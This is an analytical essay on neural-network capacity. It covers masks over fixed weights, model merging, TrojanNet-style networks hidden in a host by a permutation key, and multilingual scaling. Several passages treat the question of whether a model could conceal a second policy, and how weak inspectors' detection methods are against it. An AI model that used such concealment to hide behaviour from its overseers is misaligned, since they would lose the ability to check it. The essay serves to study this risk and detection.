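SupSup's accuracy hardly changed as the number of tasks grew from 10 to 2,500. But each task required storing a separate mask, so the result doesn't show that the small network itself had room for 2,500 models.

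### Counting the mask bits

The table gives total storage in multiples of one network with 32-bit weights, counting each mask as 1/32 of a network and leaving out the output layers.

| Tasks added | Separate networks | Masks over a trained network | Masks over a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| 32 | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| 320 | 320 | 11 | 10 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 79 | 78 |

The random network takes up almost no space because a computer can regenerate it from a short seed. For a trained network, 32 masks double the storage. *The Solution for the sequential task continual learning track* (2024), a competition entry, stores its masks as one 32-bit integer per weight, with one bit for each of 32 tasks.

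In the 2,500-task experiment, the network had about 315,000 weights, which take up 1.3 megabytes at 32 bits each. At one bit per weight, its masks would take up 99 megabytes, nearly all of the system's storage.

Masks can take less than one bit per weight if most of their entries are the same. For SplitImageNet, Wortsman and colleagues stored only the positions of the weights that each mask switched on, using 16 bits per position. This takes less space than a full list of 0s and 1s if fewer than one weight in 16 is on. The total for 100 tasks was 195 megabytes, so each mask could switch on at most about 980,000 of ResNet-50's 25 million weights, or just under 4%. Ordinary compression software can also shrink masks. In *Self-Masking Networks for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2024), a mask was 3.1% of the size of a fully fine-tuned network before compression and about 1.3% when both files were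 compressed. In the competition entry, however, a standard compression method saved too little space to be worth the computation.

The 32-fold saving also depends on how many bits the separate networks use to store each weight. Language models usually have 16-bit weights, so 16 masks would take up as much room as the model. If the weights were rounded to 8 bits, only eight masks would. The advantage is smaller still when measured in information. If a trained weight holds 2 to 3.6 bits, as the memorisation experiments found, a one-bit mask entry can hold 28% to 50% as much.

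### In what sense the models are in the weights

SupSup's random weights contain no knowledge of any task. The computer generates them from a seed before training begins, and a different seed would have worked just as well. Everything the system learns is in the masks, apart from a few averages it stores to keep each layer's outputs in a standard range. But the masks are useless without the right seed, because each one selects connections that work together in that particular network.

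*Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (Pensia, Nagle and colleagues, 2020) proved that masking one sufficiently large random network can approximate every network of a given smaller size, so saying that a random network "contains" a model means little. The random network must be twice as deep as the target and wider by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the target's size and of the accuracy required.

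Their proof builds each target weight from a sum of random ones. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, and the sums of those subsets are so closely spaced that one will probably be very near any chosen value between −0.5 and 0.5. Each additional number doubles the number of subsets, which is why the extra width grows so slowly. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to choose the subsets, and finding the best one is computationally hard in general. Edge-popup searches for a mask that performs well, rather than one that copies a known network.

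*The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, and to whole transformers without normalisation layers. A large enough random transformer of this kind therefore contains an approximation of every smaller one with a similar structure, including any policy that such a transformer could carry out. This alone does not make the random network dangerous, because the difficult part is specifying which policy to extract.

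A counting argument puts a number on that work. Different target networks need different masks, so there must be at least as many masks as distinguishable targets. For a single layer with d inputs and d outputs, a bound restated in *On the Sparsity of the Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) implies that the mask needs at least about

d² × log₂(1/(2ε)) bits,

where ε is the permitted error. With ε = 0.01, this is 5.6 bits for each of the target's d² weights. At one bit per random weight, the random layers must have at least 5.6 times as many weights as the target. Masking therefore moves a model's information out of the weights and into the mask without reducing the amount required.

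*Piggyback* is an intermediate case, because its shared weights hold real knowledge of photographs, on which every task draws.

If a host network had to store the mask for a concealed second policy in its own weights, an arbitrary mask over every weight would use 28% to 50% of its capacity, by the same comparison as before. A mask that switched off one weight in a thousand would need about 0.011 bits per weight, or 0.3% to 0.6% of capacity. The capacity needed depends mainly on how much the second policy differs from the first.

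### Storing the masks in a network of fixed size

Wortsman and colleagues also tried to stop storage from growing with each task by putting the masks into a Hopfield network, a type of memory that stores patterns as stable states. Given a partial or distorted pattern, the network moves step by step towards a stored one.

A Hopfield network for patterns of d entries, each +1 or −1, keeps a d-by-d table of numbers. Storing a pattern adds a small amount to every number, so the table stays the same size however many patterns it holds. To retrieve a mask, the system starts from the average of all the masks and adjusts it by gradient descent. The early steps mainly favor a mask that makes the fixed network confident about the current inputs, and later steps give increasing weight to reaching one of the Hopfield network's stable states. In the experiment, this took about 30 steps, each using a batch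 of 64 images from the same task.

The main problem is the table's size, which grows with the square of the mask's length. The test network had two hidden layers of 2,048 units and about 5.8 million weights. A mask over all the weights would have needed a table of 34 trillion numbers. Wortsman and colleagues therefore masked the outputs of the hidden units, which reduced the mask to 4,096 entries but gave it far less control over the network.

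Even then, a single table for the whole mask holds 16.8 million numbers, or 67 megabytes at 32 bits each. The experiment stored five masks, which would have taken up 2.5 kilobytes as plain lists. The table would take less space than the lists only after about 131,000 masks. By the standard estimate for the simplest storage rule, a Hopfield network of this size can reliably recall fewer than 600 random patterns. Wortsman and colleagues used a better rule, but it still could not store nearly 131,000 masks.

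On the only benchmark tested, MNIST split into five tasks of two digits each, the method averaged 97.43% accuracy. Whenever the system recovered the right mask, it performed as well as if it had been given that mask. So a network can retrieve a mask from a fixed-size memory, but here the memory was far larger than the masks.

### Masks for language models and fine-tuned models

More recent work applies masks to trained language models. In *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters until further training made them worse. They then froze the weights and learned a mask from the same data. The mask raised the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on an instruction-following test from 59.6% to 65.6%, while continued fine-tuning lowered it to 57.5% and a random mask lowered it to 58.8%. The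 gains in mathematics were much smaller, at about half a point for the same model.

These masks show that removing a well-chosen set of weights can noticeably change a large model's behaviour. However, they refine a skill the model already has, so they are not evidence that it can store a second one. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies masking to models that handle both images and text, and proposes keeping one shared model with a binary mask for each task.

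Masks can also retrieve fine-tuned models that have been added together. Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Task Information for Improved Model Merging and Compression*, summed the changes that fine-tuning had made to several copies of one base model. Each task's mask keeps an entry of the sum if that entry is closer than zero to the task's own change. If one task changed a weight by 0.3 and the others together changed it by −0.1, the sum is 0.2. The mask keeps this entry because keeping it leaves an error of 0.1, while dropping it leaves an error of 0.3. The method requires no training apart from tuning one number that makes the rule stricter or looser. With 20 image tasks, it cut storage by a factor of about seven and retained 99.7% of the original performance.

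Unlike in SupSup, the shared numbers here contain what the tasks learned. In a control experiment, Wang and colleagues let each of eight tasks change a different eighth of the weights, so that adding the changes together lost nothing. The combined model still reached only 76.6% of the separate models' accuracy, almost the same as the 77.0% for ordinary fine-tuning, because the other tasks' changes disrupted each task's calculation. Masking out those changes restores the original models exactly. Two behaviours can therefore interfere even if they are stored in separate weights, unless something switches one of them off.

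*Learning to Recover Task Experts from a Multi-Task Merged Model* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) replaced masks with a small added network that predicts a correction to the merged weights for each task. This method recovered over 95% of the separate models' performance. Since all the tasks start from the same merged weights, much of what distinguishes them must be in the added network.

A related method also stores one bit per weight for each fine-tuned model, but the bit records whether fine-tuning raised or lowered the weight. Each weight is then moved up or down by a standard amount to rebuild the model. In *Per-Axis Weight Deltas for Frequent Model Updates*, Kuyumdzhiev and Cholakov (2025) learned a separate amount for each row or column of a weight matrix. Their reconstruction of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 70.2% on five tests of common sense and basic science, compared with 69.3%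 for the original, and its file was about a fifth of the size. The comparison omits the base model's scores, so it is unclear how much of that accuracy depended on the stored bits.

One-bit compression did much worse in harder tests. *D-QRELO* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models with extensive fine-tuning, mostly in mathematics, programming and following instructions. On average, the models lost 56% of their gains from fine-tuning. One model's score on school mathematics fell from 88.9% to 39.2%. Adding a second correction, for a total of two bits per weight, reduced the average loss to 6%.

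Li and colleagues traced the difference to the amount of fine-tuning. When they increased the training data for one model from 100,000 examples to 14 million, the average change to a weight more than quadrupled, and the changes became less regular and harder to compress. One bit per weight can therefore be enough to store a lightly fine-tuned copy of a model, but a copy that has learned much more needs more storage.

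## Secret networks hidden in a host network's weights

Masks over fixed weights contain most of what is learned for each task, so they are weak evidence of how much the weights themselves can hold. A short key is a better test because it is too small to store a model, so everything the hidden network has learned must be in the shared weights. In *On Hiding Neural Networks Inside Neural Networks* (2020), Guo, Wu and Weinberger hid a second network in a host network with a key of a few hundred bits, short enough to replace with a memorable password.

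They called the method TrojanNet and studied it as a possible form of industrial espionage. An employee could hide a valuable private model inside an ordinary one that the company planned to release, and an accomplice with the key could recover it. They asked how much accuracy the host would lose and whether an inspector could tell that it contained a second network.

### One set of numbers in two orders

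The key sets a permutation, a rule for reordering the weights in each layer. The weights perform a public task in their usual order and a secret one when permuted. For example, a neuron with weights (2, −1, 3, 0) and inputs (1, 2, 1, 0) outputs 3. If the key reorders the weights to (0, 3, 2, −1), the same inputs produce 8. A real key shuffles the weights of a whole layer, so a weight that connects two neurons in the host usually connects a different pair in the hidden network.

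Gradient descent trains the two networks together by lowering the sum of their losses, so each weight settles at a value that suits both of its positions. A model retrieved with a sign or rotation key contains noise from the others, but here the reordered weights are exactly the hidden network. The two networks interfere with each other during training instead, when their tasks need different values for the same weight. They cannot share features, because a group of weights that is useful in one order is scattered in the other.

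The hidden network does nothing until someone with the key rearranges the weights. Without the key, the host does no better on the secret task than a random network.

### Accuracy with two and four tasks

Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on four image datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and traffic signs. The table compares networks trained on one dataset each with a single network trained on all four, which uses a different order of its weights for each dataset.

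| Dataset | Alone, batch normalisation | All four, batch normalisation | Alone, group normalisation | All four, group normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.45% | 93.83% | 93.35% | 90.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.14% | 74.89% | 68.22% | 65.81% |
| House numbers | 97.94% | 97.73% | 97.87% | 96.75% |
| Traffic signs | 97.61% | 97.52% | 97.83% | 97.11% |

With batch normalisation, adding a second network barely reduced accuracy. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 94.33% when the same weights also held a CIFAR-100 network, a drop about as large as the variation between training runs. The largest drop for any pair of these tasks was 0.45 percentage points. Accuracy fell more in one case that mixed two types of task. When the network had to estimate house numbers as a quantity instead of choosing a label, adding a traffic-sign task lowered its accuracy from 95.82% to 94.04%.

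Batch normalisation keeps each layer's outputs in a standard range, using averages collected during training. Those averages depend on the order of the weights, so Guo and colleagues stored a separate set for each key. The extra sets take up little space, but they would show an inspector that the host contained more than one network.

Group normalisation calculates its averages afresh for each input, so it needs no separate set for each key. With group normalisation, pairs of tasks still lost less than one point, but four tasks lost much more. The error on CIFAR-10 rose by half, from 6.65% to 9.96%, compared with about a ninth under batch normalisation. Batch normalisation's separate averages may have helped each network adapt the shared weights to its own task, but the experiment did not test this.

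### Ten networks, each with a tenth of the capacity

To test how many networks one set of weights could hold, Guo and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with up to ten keys on a single dataset. With ten keys and batch normalisation, the average network lost 1.5 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. The smaller ResNet-18 lost more on both.

They compared these networks with HashedNet, a compression method that makes many weights share one value. A HashedNet compressed by a factor of ten keeps the full network's layout but has only a tenth as many separate values to train. If K hidden networks divide the host's parameters fairly, each should perform like a HashedNet with 1/K of the parameters. Their accuracies were nearly identical on both datasets for every K tested, up to ten.

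A second comparison tested whether the hidden networks differed from one another. Averaging the predictions of several networks improves accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Averaging the hidden networks' predictions helped about as much as averaging those of separately trained networks. With two or three keys, the combined accuracy was close to that of the same number of full-sized networks, but with five or ten it was lower because each hidden network was weaker.

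Packing therefore divided the host's capacity, counted in parameters, and accuracy fell only slightly because the tasks needed so little of that capacity. With ten keys, each network has the equivalent of 2.5 million of ResNet-50's 25 million weights. The labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images contain about 166,000 bits, which 83,000 parameters could hold at 2 bits each, though a network that classifies new images has to do more than memorise labels. The loss of 1.5 points mainly reflects how little CIFAR-10 accuracy falls when a network shrinks tenfold. The same division would reduce accuracy far more on a task that needed all 25 million weights.

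### Language models with a public and a private order

In the most recent follow-up, *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to language models. They wanted to let developers publish a model's weights while reserving some abilities for people with a key, which is not a covert use. They trained models with 180 million and 650 million parameters. Their key swaps neurons between layers, and does the same with attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer), moving about 5% of the weights.

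The public and keyed models share most of their weights and features, as a host and a concealed second policy probably would. El Feghali and colleagues first trained both models together on English. They then put the weights in the keyed order and trained only the movable 5% of them on private material, with a penalty that discouraged changes in the public model's behaviour.

The 180-million-parameter public model needed about 6% more training steps than an ordinary model to reach the same loss. That figure reflects more than capacity, because the public model had no direct influence over the movable weights during training and had to learn to work around them. Moving more of the weights slightly raised the loss of both models.

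Private training succeeded in each of three tests:

- On Spanish text, the keyed model's loss fell steadily, while the public model did not improve.
- After training on instructions, the larger keyed model won more than 85% of comparisons on a test of instruction-following. The public model won about 15%.
- The smaller keyed model learned 400 invented biographies perfectly, and the public model recalled none of them.

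The biographies require little storage. Each gives an age, a profession, a hobby and a salary, which together contain about 42 bits, so 400 people need less than 17,000 bits. The movable weights number about nine million and could hold about 18 million bits at 2 bits each. The Spanish test required much more storage, and the keyed model did about as well as an ordinary model that trained the same weights without a key. A separate adapter with 1% as many parameters as the model also did about as well, so reusing 5% of the host's weights was not an especially efficient way to store Spanish. The key does need less extra storage than the adapter. In its most compact form, it would take about 6 kilobytes for the smaller model, compared with 3 megabytes for the adapter.

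El Feghali and colleagues also gave the smaller model three keys, each moving a different 5% of the weights, and taught it German, Turkish and Spanish in turn. Its loss on English changed by less than 0.005 throughout. These models probably had spare capacity, since they trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, compared with 17,000 for Marek and colleagues' saturated model.

Applying a random key to a network that never trained with it does not produce a useful second model. When El Feghali and colleagues shuffled 5% of the weights of Qwen-3-8B, an ordinary language model, its score on a broad knowledge exam fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. Fine-tuning could not fully repair a small model after the same treatment. The second order of the weights has to be part of training from early on, or a later stage has to repair the damage.

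### Hosts not much larger than the network they hide

TrojanNet's hidden networks each use all of the host's weights. *Towards Deep Network Steganography* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured a different arrangement, in which the hidden network's weights stay fixed and only the remaining weights are trained for the host's task. This arrangement resembles PackNet with the secret task trained first.

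In the main test, the host was 1.52 times the size of the hidden network, so only about a third of its weights were free to learn the public task. The hidden network, which recognised types of clothing, kept its full accuracy of 93.67%. The host reached 90.52% on CIFAR-10, compared with 91.45% for a network of the same design with all its weights trainable. In a second test, the hidden network removed noise from photographs and the host, which was 1.6 times its size, outlined pets in them. The host's score fell from 76.67% to 75.43%.

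Hiding the second network reduced the host's accuracy, and the loss was larger when the host had fewer weights of its own. On CIFAR-10, the host's accuracy was about 90% when it was 1.3 times the size of the hidden network, and rose as the host grew.

Related work has mostly focused on secrecy rather than on measuring capacity. *Steganography of Steganographic Networks* (2023) disguises networks built for secret communication as networks that do ordinary tasks, and *Purified and Unified Steganographic Network* (2024) describes research on hiding one network in another as still at an early stage.

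### What the theorems prove about detection

Guo and colleagues assumed an inspector who has the host's weights, knows the method and the suspected secret task, and lacks only the key. The inspector could look for a permutation of the weights that performs the secret task well. Guo and colleagues framed this search as a yes-or-no question: given a network, a set of labelled examples and a threshold L, does any permutation of the weights have an average loss below L on the examples?

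They proved that this question is NP-complete for two loss functions used to estimate quantities and two used for classification. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but a method that quickly solved every case could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose answers are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

The proof for estimating quantities uses a single-layer network whose weights are all +1 or −1. In the simplest case, each example adds up three of the weights, and the correct total is −1, which occurs only when exactly one of the three is +1. Placing the +1s so that every example comes out right is then the same as an NP-complete puzzle: choosing which statements are true so that each listed group of three contains exactly one true statement. A fast method for finding the best order of any network's weights would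 therefore solve any such puzzle. The classification proof also uses a single layer, but its weights are 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its puzzle is about arranging items in a circle.

This is a worst-case result: if NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as is commonly believed, then no fast detection method works on every network and dataset. It doesn't show that the networks people train are among the hard cases. Many NP-complete problems have hard instances that rarely occur in practice, which is why cryptographers need problems that are hard for typical, randomly generated keys. Guo and colleagues describe detection as "computationally infeasible", but their theorems do not prove this for a trained ResNet-50.

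The number of permutations doesn't prove that the hidden network is hard to find either. The 36,864 weights in one layer of ResNet-50 can be ordered in about 10^152,336 ways. A list of 36,864 numbers has just as many possible orders, yet a computer can sort it in a fraction of a second without trying them all.

The theorems also concern any permutation, whereas a hidden network's permutation comes from a key. Keys of 256 bits can produce at most 2^256 permutations, which is a tiny fraction of the total but still far too many to try. If the key came from a weak password, an inspector could try likely passwords and test each resulting network on the secret task. Neither theorem establishes how hard it is to find a permutation that came from a short key.

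### False alarms from innocent networks

An inspector who found a good permutation would still not know whether anyone had deliberately hidden a network there. Guo and colleagues took networks trained on one public task, and never on CIFAR-10, and rearranged their weights to match a separate CIFAR-10 network as closely as possible. The table compares the results with those of real hidden networks, all with group normalisation.

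| The host's other task | CIFAR-10 accuracy of an innocent network after reordering | CIFAR-10 accuracy of a real hidden network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90.6% | 92.84% |
| House numbers | 91.46% | 93.09% |
| Traffic signs | 89.51% | 92.48% |

A detector with a 90% threshold would flag two of the three innocent networks. A 92% threshold would separate the two columns, but it would miss a host with four tasks, whose CIFAR-10 network averaged only 90.04%. Results were similar for house numbers, where innocent networks reached between 93.02% and 95.36% after reordering.

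The test also shows that finding a fairly good permutation can be easy in practice, despite the theorems. The inspector only needs to train a network on the suspected task and match the host's weights to it. But the match succeeds whether or not the host contains a hidden network, so it isn't evidence of one.

Innocent networks can pass because the order of the weights can carry so much information. Qiu and Suda (2020), in *Train-by-Reconnect*, found that the neurons in a layer of a trained image network tend to have very similar weights once each neuron's weights are sorted by size. They trained networks by reordering random weights without changing any value. One misclassified about 0.24% of handwritten digits, slightly fewer than with ordinary training. Cai, Chen and Qiao (2024), in *Neural Networks Trained by Weight Permutation are Universal Approximators*, proved a limited version of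 this result. Reordering suitable fixed weights can bring a wide enough network with one input as close as desired to any continuous function on an interval.

An inspector can distinguish these cases from a real hidden network by counting bits, but only with the key. Specifying one order of 36,864 weights takes about 506,000 bits, or nearly 14 bits per weight, which is several times what training can store in a weight. When the inspector matches an innocent network to one trained on CIFAR-10, the permutation itself can therefore supply the information about CIFAR-10, much as a mask supplies it to a random network. A key of a few hundred bits is too short to do that, so if it turns the host into a good classifier, the classifier was almost certainly in the weights already.

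### Traces in the weights

An inspector might instead look for side effects of the joint training. El Feghali and colleagues found that the neurons their key moved tended to have smaller weights after private training. Given the exact number of these neurons, a simple ranking by weight size identified them with an F1 score of about 0.54, meaning that about 54% of its picks were correct. The score fell to 0.41 in the model with three keys.

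Knowing which units move doesn't reveal where they go. Even when El Feghali and colleagues applied 85% of the correct swaps, the model recalled almost none of the private biographies, and recall improved sharply only above 90%. Training the public model on half of the biographies did not make it recall the other half either. They tested only three kinds of attack, on small models, and offer no formal guarantee of security. But a faint trace in the weights could be enough for an inspector who only wants to know whether a second model exists.

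Li and colleagues tried to detect their own hidden networks in a pool of 100 hosts and 100 clean networks. A classifier given only how often weights of each size occurred was right 52.5% of the time, and a detector designed for other kinds of hidden behaviour was right 50% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. But the classifier was tested on only 40 networks and got 21 right, a sample too small to rule out a true accuracy of 65%. It also ignored where in the network each weight was.

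Better detectors exist for trojans, hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a simple classifier trained on the weights of many clean and compromised networks. Sorting the weights first was highly effective because the order of the units in a trained network is arbitrary. In one test in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), detectors that learned from raw weights outperformed those that used summaries like the one Li and colleagues tried.

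Neither result shows that such detectors would find a network hidden by a key. TrojanNet's hidden network differs from its host only in the order of the weights, which sorting discards. Sorting would, however, preserve differences in the size of the weights, like those El Feghali and colleagues found. Such a detector also needs many compromised networks to learn from, and an inspector may have only the suspect network.

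## Languages sharing one model: the capacity cost at scale

Most large language models learn many languages in a single set of weights, while few developers hide one network inside another. Languages are the best-measured case of one model learning many skills. Researchers can compare a model's loss on each language with the loss of a model trained on that language alone. They can also vary the number of languages from one to several hundred while changing little else.

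Languages also have more in common with each other than shuffled digits or networks hidden by a key do. A model of French and Spanish needs two vocabularies and two grammars, but in principle it can store most facts about the world once. A model with a concealed second policy could do the same. The bilingual model doesn't need to be given a key, because the text usually shows which language comes next.

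When a model of fixed size trains on more languages, its performance in each one falls, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Adding languages usually divides the model's parameters, its training text and its vocabulary (the list of tokens into which it splits text). Only the loss from dividing the parameters is a capacity cost. Much of the disagreement about the curse comes from experiments that divide more than one of these resources at once.

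### The first measurements

Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*, named the "curse of multilinguality" while developing XLM-R, a Facebook model for 100 languages. They trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested how accurately each could tell whether one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages improved accuracy, especially for languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Urdu. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in every language. Overall accuracy was 71.8% with 7 languages and 67.7% with 100.

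Adding languages hurt larger models less. When Conneau and colleagues widened the layers from 768 units to 960, a 30-language model matched a 7-language one. Layer weights grow with the square of the width, so about 1.6 times as many weights were enough for 4.3 times as many languages. A width of 1,152, with 2.25 times the original layer weights, was not enough for 100 languages.

Conneau and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the vocabulary, which had 150,000 tokens however many languages shared it. When a language has few tokens of its own, its words have to be split into small pieces. In another test with 100 languages, they enlarged the vocabulary from 32,000 to 256,000 tokens and narrowed the layers to keep the total parameter count constant. Accuracy rose by 2.8%, so part of what looked like a shortage of parameters came from giving too few of them to the vocabulary. These comparisons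 also didn't control for the amount of training text.

In *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?* (2023), Chang, Arnett and colleagues trained more than 10,000 small models covering 252 languages. Each model had one target language, which the researchers tokenized the same way every time. They gave the model between one million and one billion tokens in that language, then added up to a billion tokens from ten other languages without removing any of the original text. Any change in the target language's loss therefore came from adding the other languages.

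The change is expressed as an amount of text, the estimated number of tokens a single-language model of the same size would need to perform equally well. The table shows the largest average gains for languages with little text and, for languages with plenty, the losses after a billion tokens were added.

| Text in the target language | Models with about 9 million parameters | Models with about 46 million parameters |
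|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Like having 12% more text | Like having 33% more text |
| 1 billion tokens | Like losing 88% of the text | Like losing 63% of the text |

Adding other languages to the training data helped languages with little text most when the added languages had similar grammar. Languages with a billion tokens performed worse at every model size, and slightly more so when the added languages were similar. The drop was smaller in larger models, so Chang and colleagues concluded that limited capacity was the likely cause.

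Stating the drop in performance as an equivalent cut in training text makes it sound worse than it is. A very small model already trained on hundreds of millions of tokens gains little from more, so even a slight rise in its loss can correspond to a large cut in text. These models were also thousands of times smaller than today's largest, and Chang and colleagues note that larger models are less likely to run out of capacity.

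### How translation models divide their parameters

*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (Fernandes, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2023) measured the capacity cost directly in parameters. The researchers trained more than 200 translation models with 20 million to one billion parameters, mostly on two language pairs at a time. Each pair had at least 600 million example sentences, and training continued until the models had almost stopped improving, so capacity was the main limit on performance.

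The experiments varied p, the share of training examples that came from a given pair. For each pair, the loss of a model with N parameters followed the formula

L = βₚN^(−α) + L∞.

Here L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and α sets how quickly the rest shrinks as parameters are added. Only βₚ depended noticeably on p. Fernandes and colleagues then asked how large a model trained on that pair alone would have to be to reach the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives its size, which they called the effective number of parameters:

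N_eff = (β₁/βₚ)^(1/α) × N,

where β₁ is the value for a model trained only on that pair. The fraction N_eff/N doesn't depend on N. A language pair that receives half the training examples therefore gets the same fraction of a small model as of a large one.

For translation out of English, that fraction was close to p. In a billion-parameter model trained equally on German and Chinese, each language did about as well as it would in a separate model with 500 million parameters. The two tasks performed as if they shared no parameters, much like Guo and colleagues' hidden networks, each of which had the equivalent of 1/K of its host's parameters. German did no better when paired with French than when paired with Chinese.

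In translation into English, by contrast, each language pair performed as if it had clearly more than its share of the parameters. Fernandes and colleagues could not tell whether this was because both tasks produced English or because reading several languages is easier to combine in one model than writing them.

Even in translation out of English, a language pair with a small share of the training did better than that share would predict. With 5% of the examples, German performed like a separate model with more than 15% of the parameters. For translation into English, 5% of the examples gave the performance of a separate model with more than 30% of the parameters. A skill that makes up a small part of training can therefore perform as well as a separate model with a much larger share of the parameters.

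Shaham, Elbayad and colleagues (2022), in *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation*, found much less interference between languages in most of their models. They measured it by comparing the loss of a model trained on several language pairs with that of a model of the same size trained on one. In one test, English-to-Spanish translation had 15 million example sentences, a fifth of the training data. Interference was severe in models with 11 million and 44 million parameters and absent at 176 million. At 704 million, training on the other languages improved the Spanish translations.

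The amount of competing text mattered more than the number of languages it came from. When Shaham and colleagues kept the competing text at 15.2 million sentences, results differed little whether it came from one language, four or fourteen. The choice of language also mattered little, except when there were only 118,000 Spanish sentences. French then helped Spanish more than Chinese did, if the model was large enough.

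Interference also depended on the ratio of parameters to Spanish text. A model with 176 million parameters and 15.2 million Spanish sentences showed about as much interference as one with a quarter of the parameters and a quarter of the sentences. When Spanish had 3.8 million sentences, training on 32 times as much text in other languages reduced the largest model's loss by more than 10%.

That ratio probably explains why Fernandes and colleagues found so little benefit from sharing. Their largest model had about 0.6 sentences per parameter for each language pair. In Shaham and colleagues' test, interference was severe at 0.35 Spanish sentences per parameter and absent at 0.09. By this rough comparison, all of Fernandes and colleagues' models were short of capacity. Sharing hurts performance when a model has more to learn than it can hold, like Marek and colleagues' saturated language model,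 but can be harmless or even helpful when the model has spare capacity.

Shaham and colleagues also traced some interference to how developers choose training examples. Each language's share of the examples is proportional to the amount of its text raised to the power 1/T, where T is called the sampling temperature. If one language has 99 times as much text as another, the smaller language supplies 1% of the examples at T = 1 and about 28% at T = 5, a common choice. For the two larger model sizes, T = 1 or T = 2 often worked better for both common and rare languages, so some earlier reports of severe interference may reflect a poorly chosen temperature as well as limited capacity.

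### A formula for adding languages

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) extended these measurements to language models with up to eight billion parameters. About 120 of its 774 training runs tested the curse of multilinguality. In these runs, models of about ten sizes were trained on each of 12 mixtures, which contained 4 to 50 languages with equal amounts of text per language. The number of languages affected the loss more than model size or the amount of text did. Adding languages did less harm to larger models and to models trained on more text, though size helped more.

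They fitted the results, along with those of models trained on one or two languages, to the formula

L = L∞ + A × K^φ/N^α + B × K^ψ/D^β.

L is the loss in one language, K the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in that language. A, B and the exponents come from the fit. The middle term is the loss due to limited parameters, and the last is the loss due to limited text. With K = 1, the formula reduces to a standard one for models of a single language.

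The two exponents on K separate effects that earlier comparisons had mixed together. If φ is positive, other languages take up capacity that a given language could have used. If ψ is negative, the model learns from the other languages and so needs less text in that one. Longpre and colleagues found φ = 0.11 and ψ = −0.04, so adding languages uses some capacity but also saves some text. Their formula explained at least 87% of the variation in loss.

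Suppose a developer wants to support r times as many languages without increasing the loss in any of them. The approach that uses the least training computation is to multiply the number of parameters by r^(φ/α) and the text per language by r^(ψ/β). The total amount of text then grows by a factor of r^(1+ψ/β). The table shows the result for r = 4, along with the simplest alternative, training four separate models for different groups of languages.

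| | Original model | One model with four times the languages | Four separate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Text per language | 1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| Total text | 1 | 2.74 | 4 |
| Training computation | 1 | 3.8 | 4 |

The shared model needs 65% fewer parameters than the four separate ones combined, but training it takes only about 4% less computation, because it is larger than each separate model and has to process nearly three times as much text. It also needs about 40% more computation per token at run time than one separate model. The main advantage is in storage, as it was when engineers packed image classifiers into one network.

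### What the factor of 1.4 says about sharing

The same fit gives an estimate of how far languages share parameters. Suppose K tasks shared nothing and split the parameters evenly. Each would have N/K parameters, so its loss from limited parameters would be

A/(N/K)^α = A × K^α/N^α.

This is the middle term of Longpre and colleagues' formula with φ equal to α. If all the tasks could use every parameter without interfering with one another, φ would be zero. The ratio φ/α therefore runs from 0 for perfect sharing to 1 for no sharing.

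In Longpre and colleagues' fit, a model needs 1.4 times the parameters to cover four times the languages, so 4^(φ/α) = 1.4 and φ/α is about 0.24. Doubling the number of languages therefore takes 2^0.24, or about 1.18, times the parameters, an increase of 18% compared with 100% if the languages shared nothing. Longpre and colleagues do not report the 18%, which is calculated here from their published fit.

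The next table extends the calculation to the range of their experiments. The last column uses Fernandes and colleagues' idea of effective parameters. It gives the size, as a percentage of the shared model's, of a single-language model with the same loss from limited parameters.

| Languages | Parameters needed, from the fit | Parameters needed with no sharing | Effective share per language in a model of fixed size |
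|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.18 | 2 | 85% |
| 4 | 1.4 | 4 | 71% |
| 10 | 1.75 | 10 | 57% |
| 50 | 2.6 | 50 | 39% |

If 50 languages shared no parameters, each would have only 2% of the total. The fit also implies that each added language requires fewer extra parameters than the one before. Going from one language to two takes 18% more parameters, while going from 49 to 50 takes about 0.5% more.

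If the developer doubles the number of languages without enlarging the model, the loss from limited parameters rises by a factor of 2^0.11, or about 8%. With no sharing, it would rise by about 37%. Total loss would rise by a smaller percentage in both cases, because it also includes L∞ and the loss from limited text.

The 18% figure is uncertain. Rounding alone allows anything from 16% to 20%, because the unrounded factor could lie between 1.35 and 1.45. The value of α adds more uncertainty. A factor of 1.4 implies an α of about 0.45, but α ranged from 0.16 to 0.64 in Longpre and colleagues' separate fits for individual languages. If φ stayed at 0.11, those values would put the extra capacity needed for a doubling between 13% and 61%. That range is only a rough guide, because a fit with a different α would probably have a different φ.

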